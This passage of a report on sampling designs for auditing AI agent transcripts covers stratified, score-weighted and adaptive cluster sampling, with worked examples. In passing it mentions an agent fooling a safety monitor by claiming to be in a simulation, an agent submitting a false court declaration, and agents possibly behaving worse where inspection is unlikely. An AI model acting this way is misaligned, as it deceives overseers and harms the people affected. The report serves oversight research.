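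| Segments read per transcript | Transcripts opened | Design effect | Chance of a find | Chance with the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 26% | 5% |
| 10, at random | 1,000 | 1.1 | 25% | 17% |
| 50, at random | 200 | 1.5 | 21% | 19% |
| About 67 (every third) | 150 | 1.0 | 26% | 24% |
| All 200 | 50 | 3.0 | 10% | 9% |

If we ignore the effort of learning about each transcript's task, the team does almost as well reading ten segments from each of 1,000 transcripts as reading one from each of 10,000. Once that effort is counted, reading one segment per transcript becomes the worst plan in the table, because most of the budget goes to learning about tasks. Reading every third segment works best, but only because harmful runs here last three segments, which a real team would not know.

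Neighbouring segments are much more alike than random ones from the same transcript, so reading ten *consecutive* segments raises the design effect from 1.1 to about 2.7 and lowers the chance of finding a harmful action from 25% to 11%, before counting any extra cost.

The correlation can be much higher in other archives. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers safety tests built from families of similar prompts. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for families of ten and 3.4 for families of 25. With families of 25, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. Kaur also notes that clustering always raises the chance of finding nothing.

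The design effect multiplies the variance of an estimate, so the margin of error grows by a factor of its square root. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a design effect of 1.5, which makes a confidence interval about 22% wider. A design effect of 3, as for whole transcripts here, makes it about 73% wider.

A sample's design effect can depend on what is being estimated. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes 1,000 clustered rows of data that were as informative as about 217 independent rows for estimating the median, but 621 for the 95th percentile. The figures in the table apply to the share of harmful *segments*. A sample of whole transcripts estimates the share of harmful *transcripts* directly, since each transcript is one independent draw. With scattered segments, the team would also need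 to know how long harmful runs last, or read the rest of each transcript in which it found harm, because a transcript can contain harm even if the sampled segment is harmless.

### No theory of where harm lies

Uniform sampling is attractive mainly because the team does not have to guess where the harm is. Anthropic's monitor missed the malicious package upload when it accepted an agent's claim to be in a simulated environment. A uniform sample is as likely to include such a transcript as any other, so it can uncover problems that nobody thought to look for.

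The estimates are also simple. In a random sample of 10,000 segments from the running example, each harmful segment the reviewer finds represents 200 in the archive. The true number is 60, but the estimate will be zero about 74% of the time and 200 or more otherwise. That is far too crude to be useful on this budget, but the estimate is unbiased, and its margin of error shrinks predictably as the team reads more. Even if the reviewer finds nothing, the team can calculate an upper limit on prevalence with a shortcut called the rule of three.

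An outsider checking the estimate needs to verify only the single sampling rate and the randomness of the draw. A sample based on risk scores can also be unbiased, but the outsider would have to check the inclusion probability of every find.

Karamuk and colleagues designed a way to verify the random draw without trusting the company that holds the data. The company first registers a cryptographic fingerprint of every item with several independent servers. A public source of random numbers that the company cannot control or predict then determines which items the company must reveal.

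The procedure also has to stop the company from drawing repeatedly and publishing only the sample it likes best. If ten of 1,000 items are bad and the auditor reads 100, a single draw misses all ten about 35% of the time. With five secret draws, the company could get at least one clean sample 88% of the time. The servers therefore accept only one registration, under a name that the company and the auditor agree on in advance. The servers cannot verify that the company registered every transcript, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the archive is complete.

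## What does sampling by risk score gain, and what can it miss?

Sampling by the monitor's risk scores can find far more harm than uniform sampling for the same amount of reading. In the running example, with 10,000 readings, uniform sampling finds on average 0.3 of the 20 harmful transcripts, while sampling weighted towards high scores can find about 11. The prevalence estimate may get better or worse, depending on how many readings the team keeps for low-scoring segments.

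Suppose the monitor scores each of the two million segments. The top-scoring 1%, or 20,000 segments, contains 42 of the 60 harmful ones, all from 14 transcripts. The other 18 come from six transcripts that score low, so they are among the remaining 1.98 million segments.

### Reading only the top scores

The team could spend its whole budget reading a random half of the top group. It would then miss a harmful transcript only if all three of that transcript's harmful segments fell in the unread half. The chance of that is one in eight, so the team can expect to find about 12 of the 14 transcripts.

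The team read half the group, so it might estimate the total number of harmful segments by doubling the number it found. This gives 42 on average, but the true total is 60. The root-mean-square error is 19 segments, smaller than for any of the unbiased designs below, but the team can't know the error is this small because it has read none of the low-scoring segments.

### Stratified sampling and Neyman allocation

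In stratified sampling, the team divides the archive into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Every segment then has a known, nonzero chance of being selected, so the team can weight the harmful actions it finds to get an unbiased estimate of the total.

The strata can come from a risk score or from simpler signs. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that hit tool errors or step limits, and at successes that took suspiciously few steps. Picking such runs by hand only helps find harmful actions. To estimate prevalence as well, a team can treat each sign as a stratum, sample at random within it, and also sample runs with none of the signs.

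For example, a monitor might flag 100 of 1,000 transcripts. Twenty of the flagged transcripts are harmful, and so are nine of the other 900. The team reads 40 flagged transcripts and 90 unflagged ones, so each flagged transcript it reads stands for 2.5 and each unflagged one for ten. If it finds eight harmful transcripts in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample, it estimates $8 \times 2.5 + 1 \times 10 = 30$ harmful transcripts, close to the true total of 29.

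The split between 40 and 90 follows Neyman allocation, a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman developed in 1934. For a fixed number of readings $n$, it gives the estimate with the smallest variance:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h \sigma_h}{\sum_k N_k \sigma_k}$$

Here $N_h$ is the size of stratum $h$ and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of its labels. If a share $p_h$ of the stratum is harmful, $\sigma_h$ is $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, which is 0.4 for the flagged transcripts and about 0.1 for the rest. Multiplying each standard deviation by the size of its stratum gives 40 and 90, so the team splits its 130 readings in that ratio.

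With this split, the estimate has a standard deviation of 10.2. If the team instead reads 13% of each group (proportional allocation), the standard deviation is 13.0. Without dividing the transcripts into groups, it is 13.7, and the team would have to read about 212 transcripts instead of 130 to match the 10.2 from Neyman's rule.

When harm is rare, $\sigma_h$ is close to $\sqrt{p_h}$, so a group with a hundred times the rate of harm should get only about ten times the sampling rate. A team estimating the rate of harm should therefore favour high scores much less than a team trying to find harmful actions.

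Zuev (2013), in *Neyman Allocation vs Proportional Allocation*, points out two drawbacks of the rule. It depends on each $\sigma_h$, which the team generally does not know before it samples. And if a survey measures several things, such as overselling and monitor evasion, there is usually no single allocation that is best for all of them. The first drawback is especially awkward for rare harm, because a pilot sample of low-scoring segments will probably find none. The estimated $\sigma_h$ would then be zero, and the formula would give that group no readings.

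Mohl and colleagues used stratified sampling to check how well automated scanners detect flaws in AI benchmarks. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people read 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not, and they weighted each result by the inverse of the transcript's chance of being selected. They wanted about 100 confirmed flaws, enough to measure what share of flaws a scanner catches, but struggled to collect that many even with this design. One scanner appeared to catch 74% of tool failures, with a 95% interval from 42% to 100%.

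The gain also depends on how well the score separates bad cases from good ones. On CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, the scanners wrongly flagged almost every transcript for giving the agent access to the answers, probably because the tasks involve hunting for hidden information. Such a flag would be little help in stratifying the transcripts.

### The running example with two strata

The team now spends 8,000 readings on the top group and 2,000 on the rest. It reads 40% of the top group, so it misses all three harmful segments of a given transcript with probability $0.6^3$, or about 22%. On average it finds $14 \times 0.784$, or about 11, of the 14 high-scoring transcripts. It reads about one in 990 of the remaining segments, so it has only a 2% chance of finding any of the other six transcripts.

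The table compares this plan with other ways of dividing the same budget. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimated number of harmful segments. The true number is 60.

| Readings in top group / rest | Harmful transcripts found, on average | Chance of finding any of the low-scoring six | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 9,900 (proportional) | 0.3 | 9% | 109 |
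| 1,330 / 8,670 (Neyman) | 2.7 | 8% | 68 |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 8.1 | 4% | 85 |
| 7,000 / 3,000 | 10.2 | 3% | 109 |
| 8,000 / 2,000 | 11.0 | 2% | 134 |
| 10,000 / 0 | 12.3 | 0% | No unbiased estimate |

The 8,000/2,000 plan finds many more cases than proportional allocation but gives a less precise estimate. Harm is about 230 times as common in the top group, so Neyman's rule calls for sampling that group at about 15 times the rate of the rest. The 8,000/2,000 plan samples it at almost 400 times the rate. Moving 1,000 readings from the top group to the rest makes the estimate as precise as under proportional allocation and reduces the expected number of finds by less than one. An even split gives a clearly better estimate and still finds about eight harmful transcripts.

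Stratifying with proportional allocation lowers the variance by only about 0.1% compared with a simple random sample, because the top group is so small that the team reads just 100 segments from it.

### One find with a low score

In the 8,000/2,000 plan, each harmful segment found in the top group counts 2.5 times in the estimate, and each one found in the rest counts 990 times. About 98% of the time, the team finds no harmful segments in the rest. In that case, if it has found 17 in the top group, its estimate is $17 \times 2.5$, or 42.5.

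The usual 95% interval around that estimate runs from about 27 to 58, which excludes the true total of 60. The interval is too narrow because all 2,000 readings in the low-scoring group had the same label, so the standard formula gives that group a variance of zero. The team needs an upper limit for that group, such as one from the rule of three.

If the team finds one harmful segment in the rest, the estimate rises from 42.5 to 1,032.5, 17 times the true total, and the interval runs from zero to about 3,000. The estimator is still unbiased, but neither estimate is much use alone.

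A team with such a sample should report the two groups separately. It can estimate about 42 harmful segments in the top group, give or take 16, and state a much wider range for the low-scoring group. A harmful segment found in the low-scoring group is still a useful example, because it shows the team a kind of harm that its monitor rates as safe. If the team retrains the monitor on that example, it should still use the original selection chances for the estimate, because the sample was drawn with those chances.

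### Sampling in proportion to a score

Dividing scores into two groups discards information, since the segment ranked 20,000th gets the same chance as the one ranked first. The team can instead give each item its own chance of selection, based on its score. If it makes $n$ independent draws and allows the same item to come up more than once, it can use the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator:

$$\hat{T}_{HH} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

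Here $y_i$ is the value recorded on draw $i$, and $p_i$ is the chance of picking that item on any one draw. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator uses the chance that an item enters the sample at all, and counts a repeated item once. For a small sample from a large archive, the two estimators give nearly the same result.

Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a set of course notes, estimates the number of palm trees on 100 islands from four draws, where each island's chance of being drawn is proportional to its area. An island with 5% of the land and 50 trees is drawn twice, and each of those draws gives an estimate of $50/0.05$, or 1,000 trees in total. The other two draws give estimates of 1,400 and 1,250. The final estimate is the average of the four, 1,162.5. If every island had the same number of trees per square mile, every draw would give the exact total.

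Risk scores can't work that well, because each segment is either harmful or harmless. Most draws contribute zero, and a few contribute a lot. If the score is an accurate probability of harm, the variance is smallest when the team samples in proportion to the score's *square root*. This is Neyman's rule again, with each segment as its own stratum.

### Pinterest's prevalence system

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for over a year at Pinterest, a site where people share images. It estimates what share of each day's views went to content that broke a given policy. Each item $j$ gets a sampling weight:

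$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\left(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon\right), \qquad p_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}$$

$C_j$ is the number of views, and $s_j$ is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponent $\nu$ controls how strongly views affect selection, and $\gamma$ does the same for the risk score. Setting both to zero gives a uniform sample of items. Setting $\nu = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$ samples by views alone. Pinterest's production system sets both to 1.

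The small constant $\epsilon$ is a floor that keeps every item selectable, even if its score is zero. New content may not have a score yet, so the system gives it a typical one, such as the day's median. The following invented example, with $\nu = \gamma = 1$, shows the floor's effect.

| Item | Views | Score | Chance per draw, tiny floor | Weight of one draw, relative to A | Chance per draw, floor of 0.05 | Weight of one draw, relative to A |
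|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.90 | 82% | 1 | 56% | 1 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.10 | 9% | 9 | 9% | 6 |
| C | 10,000 | 0.01 | 9% | 90 | 35% | 16 |

A higher floor draws more items that look safe, but it limits how much any one of them can change the estimate. With scores between zero and one and a floor of 0.05, no draw can count more than 21 times as much as another. Dobi and colleagues recommend a floor below the lowest observed score and use one in a million in their simulations. A floor that low keeps the estimator unbiased in principle but does little to limit the weight of a violating item with a score near zero.

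To draw the sample in one pass, the system gives each item a random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1, computes $-\log(U_j)/w_j$, where $w_j$ is the item's weight, and keeps the $m$ items with the smallest results. Items with larger weights are more likely to be kept. The Hansen-Hurwitz formula assumes that an item can be picked more than once, which this method doesn't allow, but Pinterest found that the two designs gave similar estimates in large populations.

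A language model then labels each sampled item against the written policy. Before launching a measurement, Pinterest checks the model's labels against the majority vote of three human reviewers. The risk score affects only which items enter the sample, and the estimator corrects for that:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

$Y_i$ is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 otherwise. The numerator estimates the number of views of violating content, and the denominator estimates all views.

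### Effective sample size and tuning

Reweighting makes some draws count more than others. The *effective sample size* summarises how uneven the weights are:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}, \qquad a_i = \frac{C_i}{p_i}$$

Four draws with equal weights have an effective sample size of four. If one draw has nine times the weight of each of the other three, the effective sample size falls to about 1.7.

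Pinterest chooses its settings for a new policy in four steps:

1. Decide how small a weekly change the measurement must detect, guess the current prevalence, and calculate the effective sample size this requires.
2. Start with $\nu = 1$, with $\gamma$ at 0 or 1, and with $\epsilon$ below the lowest observed score.
3. Run $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$ for a few days, recording the effective sample size, the number of violations found and the width of the confidence interval.
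4. Raise $\gamma$ until the sample contains enough violations, but stop before the effective sample size falls below the requirement. If a few very popular items dominate, lower $\nu$.

The first step calculates the required effective sample size as $\mathrm{ESS} \approx 1.96^2\,\theta_0/h^2$, where $\theta_0$ is the guessed prevalence and $h$ is the margin of error. Measuring a prevalence of about 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points requires an effective sample of about 19,000.

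Dobi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated population of 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations. Most items had ten views or fewer, and a few had very many. Violating items tended to have high scores, but their scores overlapped somewhat with those of non-violating items. The table shows the results of 500 repeated samples of 10,000 draws for each value of $\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Effective sample size, as a share of draws | Width of the 95% interval, relative to $\gamma = 1$ |
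|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.85 |
| 1 | 43% | 1 |
| 2 | 8% | About 0.85 |
| 4 | About 1% | 2.9 |

Moving from $\gamma = 0$ to $\gamma = 1$ raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. At $\gamma = 4$, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the estimate was far worse because it depended on a few draws with very large weights. A reviewer who saw that many violations might well think the sampling had improved.

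The results also show that effective sample size alone is a poor guide to precision. The interval became much narrower even though the effective sample size fell to 43%, which by the formula in the first step should have made the interval about 50% wider. The extra violations more than made up for the uneven weights. A very low effective sample size is still a useful warning that a few draws dominate.

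Dobi and colleagues also tested less accurate risk scores, as might happen when content changes but the scoring model isn't updated. With $\gamma = 1$, moderate deterioration widened the interval by 27% and severe deterioration by 63%. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average. Effective sample size barely changed, which is why Pinterest also tracks the number of violations found.

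In production at Pinterest, the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. The company keeps the actual prevalence confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how rare those violations were.

### From content views to agent segments

The weighting, reweighting and single-pass draw all carry over directly to agent transcripts, and the single pass would suit an archive of hundreds of millions of them. A team could also use one sample for many breakdowns, as Pinterest does. If it records each segment's chance of selection, it can estimate prevalence by model, task or tool without drawing a new sample. Whenever Pinterest updates its scoring model, it also compares estimates under the old and new scores, which should agree within their margins of error. The same check would suit a team that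 often replaces its monitor.

The view count has no direct equivalent for agent actions, because an agent takes each action once, while millions of people may see one image. A team can set $C_j$ to 1, which leaves a weight of $s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon$, or set it to a measure of the stakes, such as how many people the action could affect. If the team also keeps the stakes in the estimator, it measures the share of total stakes that harmful actions account for, rather than the share of segments.

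Pinterest's labels are also much easier to produce, because an image and its caption usually make sense on their own, while a transcript segment may need ten others for context. In its typical configurations, Pinterest collects between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day for each policy. The simulated violations are about 170 times as common as harmful segments in the running example, so the favourable results at $\gamma = 1$ and 2 may not hold for much rarer harm. At such low rates, a labeller's false alarms can also outnumber the true cases.

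In Pinterest's drift test, the scores of violating items moved towards the middle of the range rather than falling almost to zero. An agent monitor can fail more abruptly, as Anthropic's did when it accepted an agent's claim to be in a simulation. A team that expects such failures should either set a much higher floor than Pinterest does or reserve a fixed part of its budget for low-scoring segments, as the running example does.

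### Running the model again

A team that can rerun the model may use *importance sampling*, which generates new outputs instead of searching old ones. The team alters the model so that harmful outputs become more common, samples from the altered version, and weights each harmful output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to that under the altered one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered the model by adjusting its internal activations. They matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 outputs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, altered the model's weights instead and tested events as rare as one in a billion, though on small models. *Weighted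 Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes leaving the model unchanged and concentrating effort on the most informative partly written outputs.

These methods estimate how often a model would fail on a given prompt. They cannot show which of 10,000 finished transcripts contain a failure, or what harm it did. They also share the problem of the 990-fold weight. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured failures in short pieces of code. In some cases, the altered model rarely produced the original model's kinds of failure, and the reweighted estimates ranged from about 1/80 of the directly measured rate to 11 times it. Extrapolating the trend in the failure rate worked better in those cases, though it was sometimes inaccurate too.

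### If agents respond to inspection

All these calculations assume that the harm is already in the archive and does not depend on how the team samples. But if agents behave worse where inspection is unlikely, sampling by risk score could shift harm into the low-scoring group.

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when they began analysing arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which also covers auditing and environmental surveillance. An inspection game has an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who may gain from breaking a rule.

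*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains why no predictable plan is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the inspectee complies, and the inspector spends effort without finding violations. If the inspector then stops, the inspectee has a reason to violate, which gives the inspector a reason to start again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) works out the simplest version of the inspection game. A violator gains $g$ and, if inspected, loses a penalty $p$. With an inspection probability of $y$, the expected payoff from violating is $g - yp$, so violating stops being worthwhile once $y$ exceeds $g/p$. If the penalty is 20 times the gain, the threshold is 5%. Each inspection reduces the inspector's payoff by $k$, and catching a violation adds $r$, so inspection is worthwhile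 only if the violation rate exceeds $k/r$. At equilibrium the inspection rate is $g/p$ and the violation rate is $k/r$, so doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged.

An inspector can do better by publicly committing to an inspection rate, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. In the example, a binding promise to inspect 6% of cases at random means that any violation would leave the violator worse off on average. The rate can be public as long as nobody can predict which cases the inspector will choose.

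The same calculation shows why exempting any part of the archive is dangerous. In the 8,000/2,000 plan, the team reads 40% of the top group, so a penalty of more than 2.5 times the gain is enough to deter a single harmful segment there. In the rest, where the team reads about one segment in 990, the penalty would have to exceed 990 times the gain. If the team never read a group, no penalty would be large enough. These multiples equal the weights of finds in each group, because both are one divided by the chance of selection.

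Timing also matters when the number of inspections is limited. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector with a fixed number of inspections, fewer than the number of periods, and an inspectee who can count them. If the inspector commits to the right random strategy, the inspectee behaves legally as long as inspections remain. A team reviewing an archive can avoid running out early by drawing its sample after all the runs have finished, when every run is still eligible.

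These works offer theories about people, companies and states, and none of them tests AI agents. An agent may not have information about how likely inspection is, and it is unclear what would count as a penalty for it. But harm can also build up in unread parts of an archive without any agent planning it. If developers correct only the failures that reviewers find, a harmful behavior that appears only in low-scoring segments will persist through each round of training.

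Selecting transcripts at random from every group protects against both possibilities and only slightly reduces the number of harmful transcripts found. In the running example, moving 2,000 readings from the top group to the rest lowers the expected number found from about 12 to 11.

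## When does searching around a find help?

A reviewer who finds a false court declaration at segment 114 will naturally read the segments on either side, then other runs of the same job. Adaptive cluster sampling builds this habit into the sampling design so the team can include the extra cases in an unbiased estimate. In the running example, it raises the expected number of harmful transcripts found from 0.3 to 1.9. It does not make the prevalence estimate more precise, though it can if reviewers also score how severe each harmful action is.

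The statistician Steven Thompson proposed this design in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (1989 preprint, published in a journal in 1990) for surveys of things that cluster, such as rare birds, mineral deposits and sexually transmitted diseases.

### The design on a small grid

Suppose a botanist wants to estimate how many rare plants grow in a field of 25 plots. The survey has four steps:

1. Visit an initial sample of plots, chosen at random.
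2. Check each plot against a condition set in advance, here that it contains at least one plant.
3. If a plot meets the condition, visit its whole neighbourhood, here the plots that share a side with it.
4. Do the same for every neighbour that meets the condition, and stop when there are no more to follow up.

The grid shows the number of plants in each plot. The botanist starts with five plots.

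| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 (edge) | 0 (edge) | 0 | 0 (start) |
| B | 0 (edge) | 2 (added) | 6 (start) | 0 (edge) | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 (edge) | 4 (added) | 0 (edge) | 0 |
| D | 0 (start) | 0 | 0 (edge) | 0 | 0 (start) |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 (start) | 0 | 3 |

Plot B3 contains plants, so the botanist visits A3, B2, B4 and C3. B2 and C3 also contain plants, so the botanist visits five more plots, all empty. The three occupied plots form a network, because starting at any one of them leads to the other two. The seven empty plots around them are edge units. Starting at an edge unit leads to no other plots. For example, D5 is empty, so a botanist who starts there does not visit E5 next to it, which contains three plants. A plot that fails the condition counts as a network of one.

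The botanist visits 14 plots in all. Half of them are edge units, which show where the patch ends but contain no plants.

### Which segments are neighbours?

The simplest neighbours of a transcript segment are the segments just before and after it. In the fee-collecting run, a reviewer who drew segment 114 would read 113 and 115 and find both harmful. The reviewer would then read 112 and 116, which are harmless edge units.

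Neighbours can also be similar actions in different runs of the same task. If the fee-collecting job ran every week, the team could treat all the form submissions in its runs as neighbours. A reviewer who found one false declaration would then check the other submissions for more.

The neighbour relation must be symmetric, so that if A is a neighbour of B, B is also a neighbour of A. The rule "after a harmful segment, read the next ten" is not symmetric, because it leads a reviewer from one harmful segment to another up to ten places later, but never back. A reviewer who started at the later segment could miss the earlier one, so the team would not know how many starting points lead to the later segment and could not calculate its inclusion probability.

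Defining a segment's neighbours as its ten most similar segments fails for the same reason. An unusual segment may have a common one on its list without being on the common segment's list. The team can avoid this by treating two segments as neighbours whenever their similarity exceeds a fixed level.

The team must also fix the relation before it reads anything. If reviewers decide what counts as similar after seeing a harmful action, the team cannot work out which other starting points would have led to the same cases. Reviewers can still follow hunches, and Meerkat, an automated tool that searches within clusters of similar transcripts, also follows leads more freely. But cases the team finds only in this way have no known inclusion probability and must stay out of the estimate.

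### Two unbiased estimators

After an adaptive search, the ordinary average over everything the team has read is biased, according to PNNL's *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Estimating a Mean*, because finds lead the team to more finds. The average over the initial sample alone is unbiased but ignores the follow-up. Thompson gives two estimators that use the follow-up as well.

The modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimator replaces the value of each initial unit with the average value of its network:

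$$\hat{T}_{HH} = \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{y}_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of units in the archive, $n$ is the size of the initial sample, and $\bar{y}_i$ is the average over the network that contains the $i$-th initial unit. In the botanist's sample, B3 gets the value 4, the average of 2, 6 and 4. The other four starting plots get zero. The estimate is $25/5 \times 4$, or 20 plants.

The modified Horvitz-Thompson estimator counts each network once, however many of its units are in the initial sample, and divides its total by its inclusion probability:

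$$\hat{T}_{HT} = \sum_{k} \frac{Y_k}{\pi_k}, \qquad \pi_k = 1 - \binom{N-m_k}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

$Y_k$ is the total for network $k$, and $m_k$ is the number of units in it. $\pi_k$ comes from the hypergeometric formula for uniform sampling, applied to a single network. For the patch of three plots, $\pi_k$ is 0.504, so the estimate is 12/0.504, or about 24 plants.

The field has 15 plants. Both estimates are too high because this sample happened to reach the larger patch, but each estimator would average exactly 15 over all possible samples. Neither estimator uses an edge unit unless it was in the initial sample, because the team can't calculate the unit's true inclusion probability when it may also border a network that nobody has found.

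### The running example

The team now spends 9,000 readings on a random initial sample of segments and keeps 1,000 for follow-up. A segment's neighbours are the adjacent segments and any segments with similar actions in other runs of the same task. If all twelve linked transcripts come from one task, their 36 harmful segments form a single network. Each of the other eight harmful transcripts forms its own network of three segments.

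The initial sample has a 15% chance ($1 - 0.9955^{36}$) of including any part of the large network and a 1.3% chance of including any given small one. The expected number of harmful transcripts found is therefore $12 \times 0.150 + 8 \times 0.013$, or 1.9. The chance of finding any harm is 24%, slightly below the 26% for uniform sampling, because the initial sample is smaller.

The average of 1.9 comes mostly from rare successes. The team finds nothing about three times in four, and finds all twelve linked transcripts about 15% of the time. Finding all twelve is valuable if the team wants to warn everyone the faulty job affected, but it does little to uncover new problems. Of the nine separate causes in the archive, the adaptive plan finds 0.26 on average, compared with 0.28 for 10,000 uniform readings.

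The gain also depends on whether the neighbour relation links the right cases. The table shows what happens if it does not. The last column gives the standard deviation of the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the number of harmful segments. The true number is 60.

| Neighbours | Harmful networks | Harmful transcripts found, on average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (10,000 uniform readings) | | 0.3 | 109 |
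| Adjacent segments only | 20 of 3 segments | 0.3 | 115 |
| Also similar actions in the same task; linked cases spread evenly over four tasks | 4 of 9 segments, 8 of 3 | 0.6 | 114 |
| Also similar actions in the same task; linked cases all in one task | 1 of 36 segments, 8 of 3 | 1.9 | 112 |

If the harmful actions share a loophole that affects several tasks, defining neighbors by task splits the network of related actions and loses most of the benefit of searching around a find.

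Even when the relation links all twelve cases, the adaptive estimate is slightly less precise than the uniform one. This comparison slightly disadvantages the adaptive plan, which uses almost none of its reserve when the initial sample finds nothing. The adaptive plan would be slightly more precise than a uniform sample of the same *average* size. In either case, the standard deviation is nearly twice the true total.

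Using the wrong estimator would be far worse. If the team divided the number of harmful segments it found by the number of segments it read, then multiplied by two million, its estimate would average more than 1,000.

### Why yes/no labels gain nothing

*Better understanding of the multivariate hypergeometric distribution* (Duan, 2021) describes the Hansen-Hurwitz version as a simple random sample from a "flattened" archive, in which each unit's value is its network's average. Flattening leaves the total unchanged but removes all variation inside networks, so the sample gives a more precise estimate.

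With yes/no labels, averaging within a network changes nothing, because every segment in a harmful network has the value 1 and every harmless segment is a network of one with the value 0. The estimate is the same as the one the team would have calculated from its initial sample, so the follow-up readings add work without improving it.

Thompson states the condition for a gain precisely. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the values across the whole archive, and $\sigma_W^2$ the part of it that lies within networks. An adaptive design with $n_1$ initial readings beats a uniform sample of $n$ readings if

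$$\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma^2} > \frac{1/n_1 - 1/n}{1/n_1 - 1/N}$$

When both samples are small compared with the archive, the right-hand side is about $1 - n_1/n$, the share of readings used for follow-up. In the running example, more than 10% of the variance would have to lie within networks, but with yes/no labels none of it does.

The Horvitz-Thompson version can do somewhat better because it counts each network only once. If two of the 9,000 initial readings fall in the large network, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimate doubles from 222 to 444, while the Horvitz-Thompson estimate stays at 240. Double hits are rare when the initial sample covers only 0.45% of the archive, so the improvement is small.

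Thompson calculated both versions for artificial maps of 400 plots. The table gives the variance of the adaptive estimate divided by that of a uniform sample with the same average number of plots. A ratio below one means the adaptive estimate has the lower variance.

| Values in the plots | Estimator | 10 initial plots | 50 initial plots | 200 initial plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, in loose patches | Hansen-Hurwitz | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
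| Counts, in loose patches | Horvitz-Thompson | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| The same map, marked only occupied or empty | Hansen-Hurwitz | 1.87 | 1.64 | 1.27 |
| The same map, marked only occupied or empty | Horvitz-Thompson | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Counts, in two tight patches covering 9 plots | Hansen-Hurwitz | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Counts, in two tight patches covering 9 plots | Horvitz-Thompson | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

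On the occupied-or-empty map, the adaptive design breaks even only once the initial sample covers an eighth of the plots. It has a clear advantage at half the plots, because a sample that large almost certainly includes part of every large network. In the running example, an eighth of the archive would be 250,000 segments.

The design does best on the map with two tight patches. Each patch has a plot with more than 80 objects next to plots with only a few, so a uniform sample usually misses the two plots that contain most of the objects.

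### Severity scores

Reviewers could create the same kind of variation by scoring severity instead of answering yes or no. In a ten-segment transcript where segments 5, 6 and 7 are harmful, filling in the form and ticking a box might each score 1, and submitting the false declaration might score 10. The reviewer draws one segment at random and reads on only if that segment is harmful.

| Segment drawn | Chance | Estimated harmful segments, with or without follow-up | Estimated total severity, no follow-up | Estimated total severity, with follow-up |
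|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 6 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 7 | 10% | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| Any other | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True total | | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Standard deviation | | 4.6 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Searching around a find leads to the same severity estimate from any of the three harmful segments, whereas the estimate otherwise depends heavily on which one the reviewer happens to draw.

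Suppose every harmful run in the running example has severities of 1, 1 and 10. The total severity is 240, and 53% of the variance lies within networks, far above the 10% threshold. The standard deviation falls from 637 with uniform sampling to 450 with the adaptive plan.

Almost all of this gain comes from reading adjacent segments. If the team follows up only those, it needs hardly any reserve and can start with nearly 10,000 readings, which lowers the standard deviation to about 440. Searching other runs doesn't improve precision here, because their harmful segments have the same pattern of severities. A broad definition of neighbours is therefore better for finding cases, but using adjacent segments alone may be better for estimating severity.

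The adaptive design also benefits because, as Thompson notes, units near a find often take less effort to examine than new ones. The saving can be large for transcripts, since a reviewer who read five segments on either side for context has already seen the neighbours.

### What happened in the field

Field surveys have mostly found what the theory predicts for finds, but the gain in precision has been unreliable.

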